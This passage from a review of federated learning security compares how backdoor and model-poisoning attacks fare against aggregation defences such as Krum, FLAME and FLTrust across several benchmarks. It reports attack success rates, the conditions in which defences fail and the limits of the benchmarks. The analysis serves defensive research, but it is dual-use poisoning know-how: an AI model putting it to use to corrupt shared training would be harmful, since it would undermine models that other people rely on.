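| Inner product manipulation | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
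| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

On CIFAR-10, random noise and reversed signs did more damage than most of the attacks designed to evade defences. *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by about one point. Zhang and colleagues explain that its formula produced too small a shift on this dataset and that the attack needs tuning by hand. On MNIST, random noise was among the weakest attacks.

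These averages weight every defence equally, including several backdoor defences that do little to remove large random updates. Zhang and colleagues note that rules such as Krum and the median can handle noise and sign flipping. Crude attacks therefore rank high partly because many of the 17 defences lack a basic filter. An operator who uses the median has more reason to worry about the refined attacks.

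The averages also combine very different results from different settings. On MNIST with one gradient per round, accuracy under Min-Max was 87.2% when clients had similar data and 27.6% when their data differed. Under random noise, it was 58.0% and 66.2%, respectively. This fits the theory that differences among honest clients make it easier for a careful attacker to go undetected. On CIFAR-10 with several local steps, Min-Max reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, which supports the objection in *FedReview* that the attack fails when clients train for longer.

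The benchmark also compares the defences. In the table below, the first two columns of figures give accuracy averaged over the model-poisoning attacks (higher is better), and the last gives the average success rate of the backdoors and other targeted attacks (lower is better).

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
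| Norm-bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% |
| Krum with buckets | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

FLTrust did best in every column, but its clean examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat it. Divide-and-Conquer had the second-best accuracy but let through more than half of the targeted attacks.

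Norm-bounding raised accuracy by 15.5 points on MNIST but hardly affected targeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that a simple norm limit is enough may therefore hold for untargeted attacks but not for backdoors. On MNIST, by contrast, Krum and Bulyan did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning but cut the success of targeted attacks by more than half.

No defence was reliable when clients' data differed. In that setting, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy under model poisoning, and the next best defences, Divide-and-Conquer and norm-bounding, averaged about 66%.

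The benchmark is broad but not very realistic. The models were LeNet-5 for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, both small by current standards, and full participation resembles a federation of organisations more than one of phones. The lack of tuning hurt defences as well as attacks. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the task. The ranking shows how methods perform with standard settings, which indicates how easy they are to use but is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

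### Backdoors when the server selects clients at random

BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, comes closer to cross-device conditions because the server selects clients at random and malicious clients attack only when selected. The attackers also do not know the server's aggregation rule. However, they control 10% of all clients, 1,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a model poisoner.

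The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, measured as in the earlier comparison with norm-bounding. The last column shows how much accuracy each rule loses when nobody attacks. The robust learning rate reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Rule | Fixed pattern | A3FL | IBA | FEMNIST accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 74.8% |
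| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 68.9% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 68.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 27.9% |

The trimmed mean and the geometric median made the fixed-pattern backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. How far the server moved the global model in each round may partly explain this. After the attack ended, the backdoor lasted 263 rounds under plain averaging, 70 under the geometric median and 20 under the trimmed mean. A higher server learning rate also produces this pattern.

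Krum did best against repeated attacks, except against IBA, whose optimised trigger partly works without any poisoning. Krum failed when all the malicious clients took part in one round and sent scaled updates, which resembled one another more than honest updates did. The backdoor then succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% under the trimmed mean. No rule in the table defended against both patterns of attack without losing too much accuracy.

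Filters that try to remove malicious clients did little better. In rounds that contained an attacker, FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum caught 83%, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. Even with that information, it caught only 26% on FEMNIST.

False alarms matter more in deployment than in a benchmark with many attackers. On FEMNIST, in rounds without any malicious client, the false positive rate was 5% for FLDetector, 39.3% for FLAME and 99.1% for BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the global model. In the example with a million phones, the server would receive 100,000 updates over 1,000 rounds, about 100 of them malicious. A filter with a 5% false positive rate would discard about 5,000 honest updates, so even if it caught every malicious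 one, only about 2% of the updates it removed would be malicious.

### How much realistic conditions weaken backdoors

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the gap between research and practice directly with a simulator called TFLlib. They used six datasets of images, text and tables. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious. The server used plain averaging without a defence. In the "practical" setting, clients held different data, slower devices trained for fewer passes, and some clients lost their connection before reporting. In the "ideal" setting, clients had reliable devices and similar data, except in FEMNIST, which was still divided by writer.

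Many papers score a backdoor by its attack success rate in the final round, which can be a brief peak. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the rate over the last 10% of rounds and reported how much it fluctuated, along with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Under ideal conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended much more on the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, the edge-case backdoor remained effective, while distributed triggers, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much less successful at every share of malicious clients tested. On the purchase data, distributed triggers succeeded at one share, but the model's general accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would notice. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10 and on both text datasets. Attacks did not always become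 more successful as the share of malicious clients grew.

The cause of the drop is unclear. The two settings differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, and Chen and colleagues attribute the result to these differences together with random selection. However, they describe a common protocol in which the server selects malicious clients at random throughout, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of selection. They also say that their attackers do not enlarge their updates, which they consider impractical because it harms general accuracy. If they applied this restriction to model replacement, which relies on enlargement, its poor performance is unsurprising.

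The paper is an unfinished preprint. The text still contains a note from one author to another, some citations are empty, and the appendix omits trigger patterns, target labels and scaling factors. Chen and colleagues also implemented untargeted attacks but left out the results because they were incomplete. Their evidence therefore supports only the claim that backdoor results from one dataset and one idealised setting do not transfer reliably, not an estimate of how much published attack results overstate the danger.

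### Defences that platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also listed the aggregation rules and security features of 14 federated learning platforms. They listed a Byzantine-robust rule for only three. IBM's framework offers Krum, and Alibaba's FederatedScope and the research platform Flower offer Krum and Bulyan. Chen and colleagues classify six of the 14, including Flower, as simulators only. Two of the eight platforms meant for real use therefore have a Byzantine-robust rule listed.

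This count is weak evidence of which defenses are used in practice. Chen and colleagues compiled it as outsiders, and a platform that offers Krum may have no customer who uses it. The list also omits a more common protection, differential privacy, which 12 of the 14 platforms support. When an operator turns it on, its limit on update length also acts as norm-bounding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated learning applications used only plain averaging in practice. This is no longer true of Google's keyboard models with differential privacy, which use the kind of limit on each client's update size that the same researchers recommend for phones.
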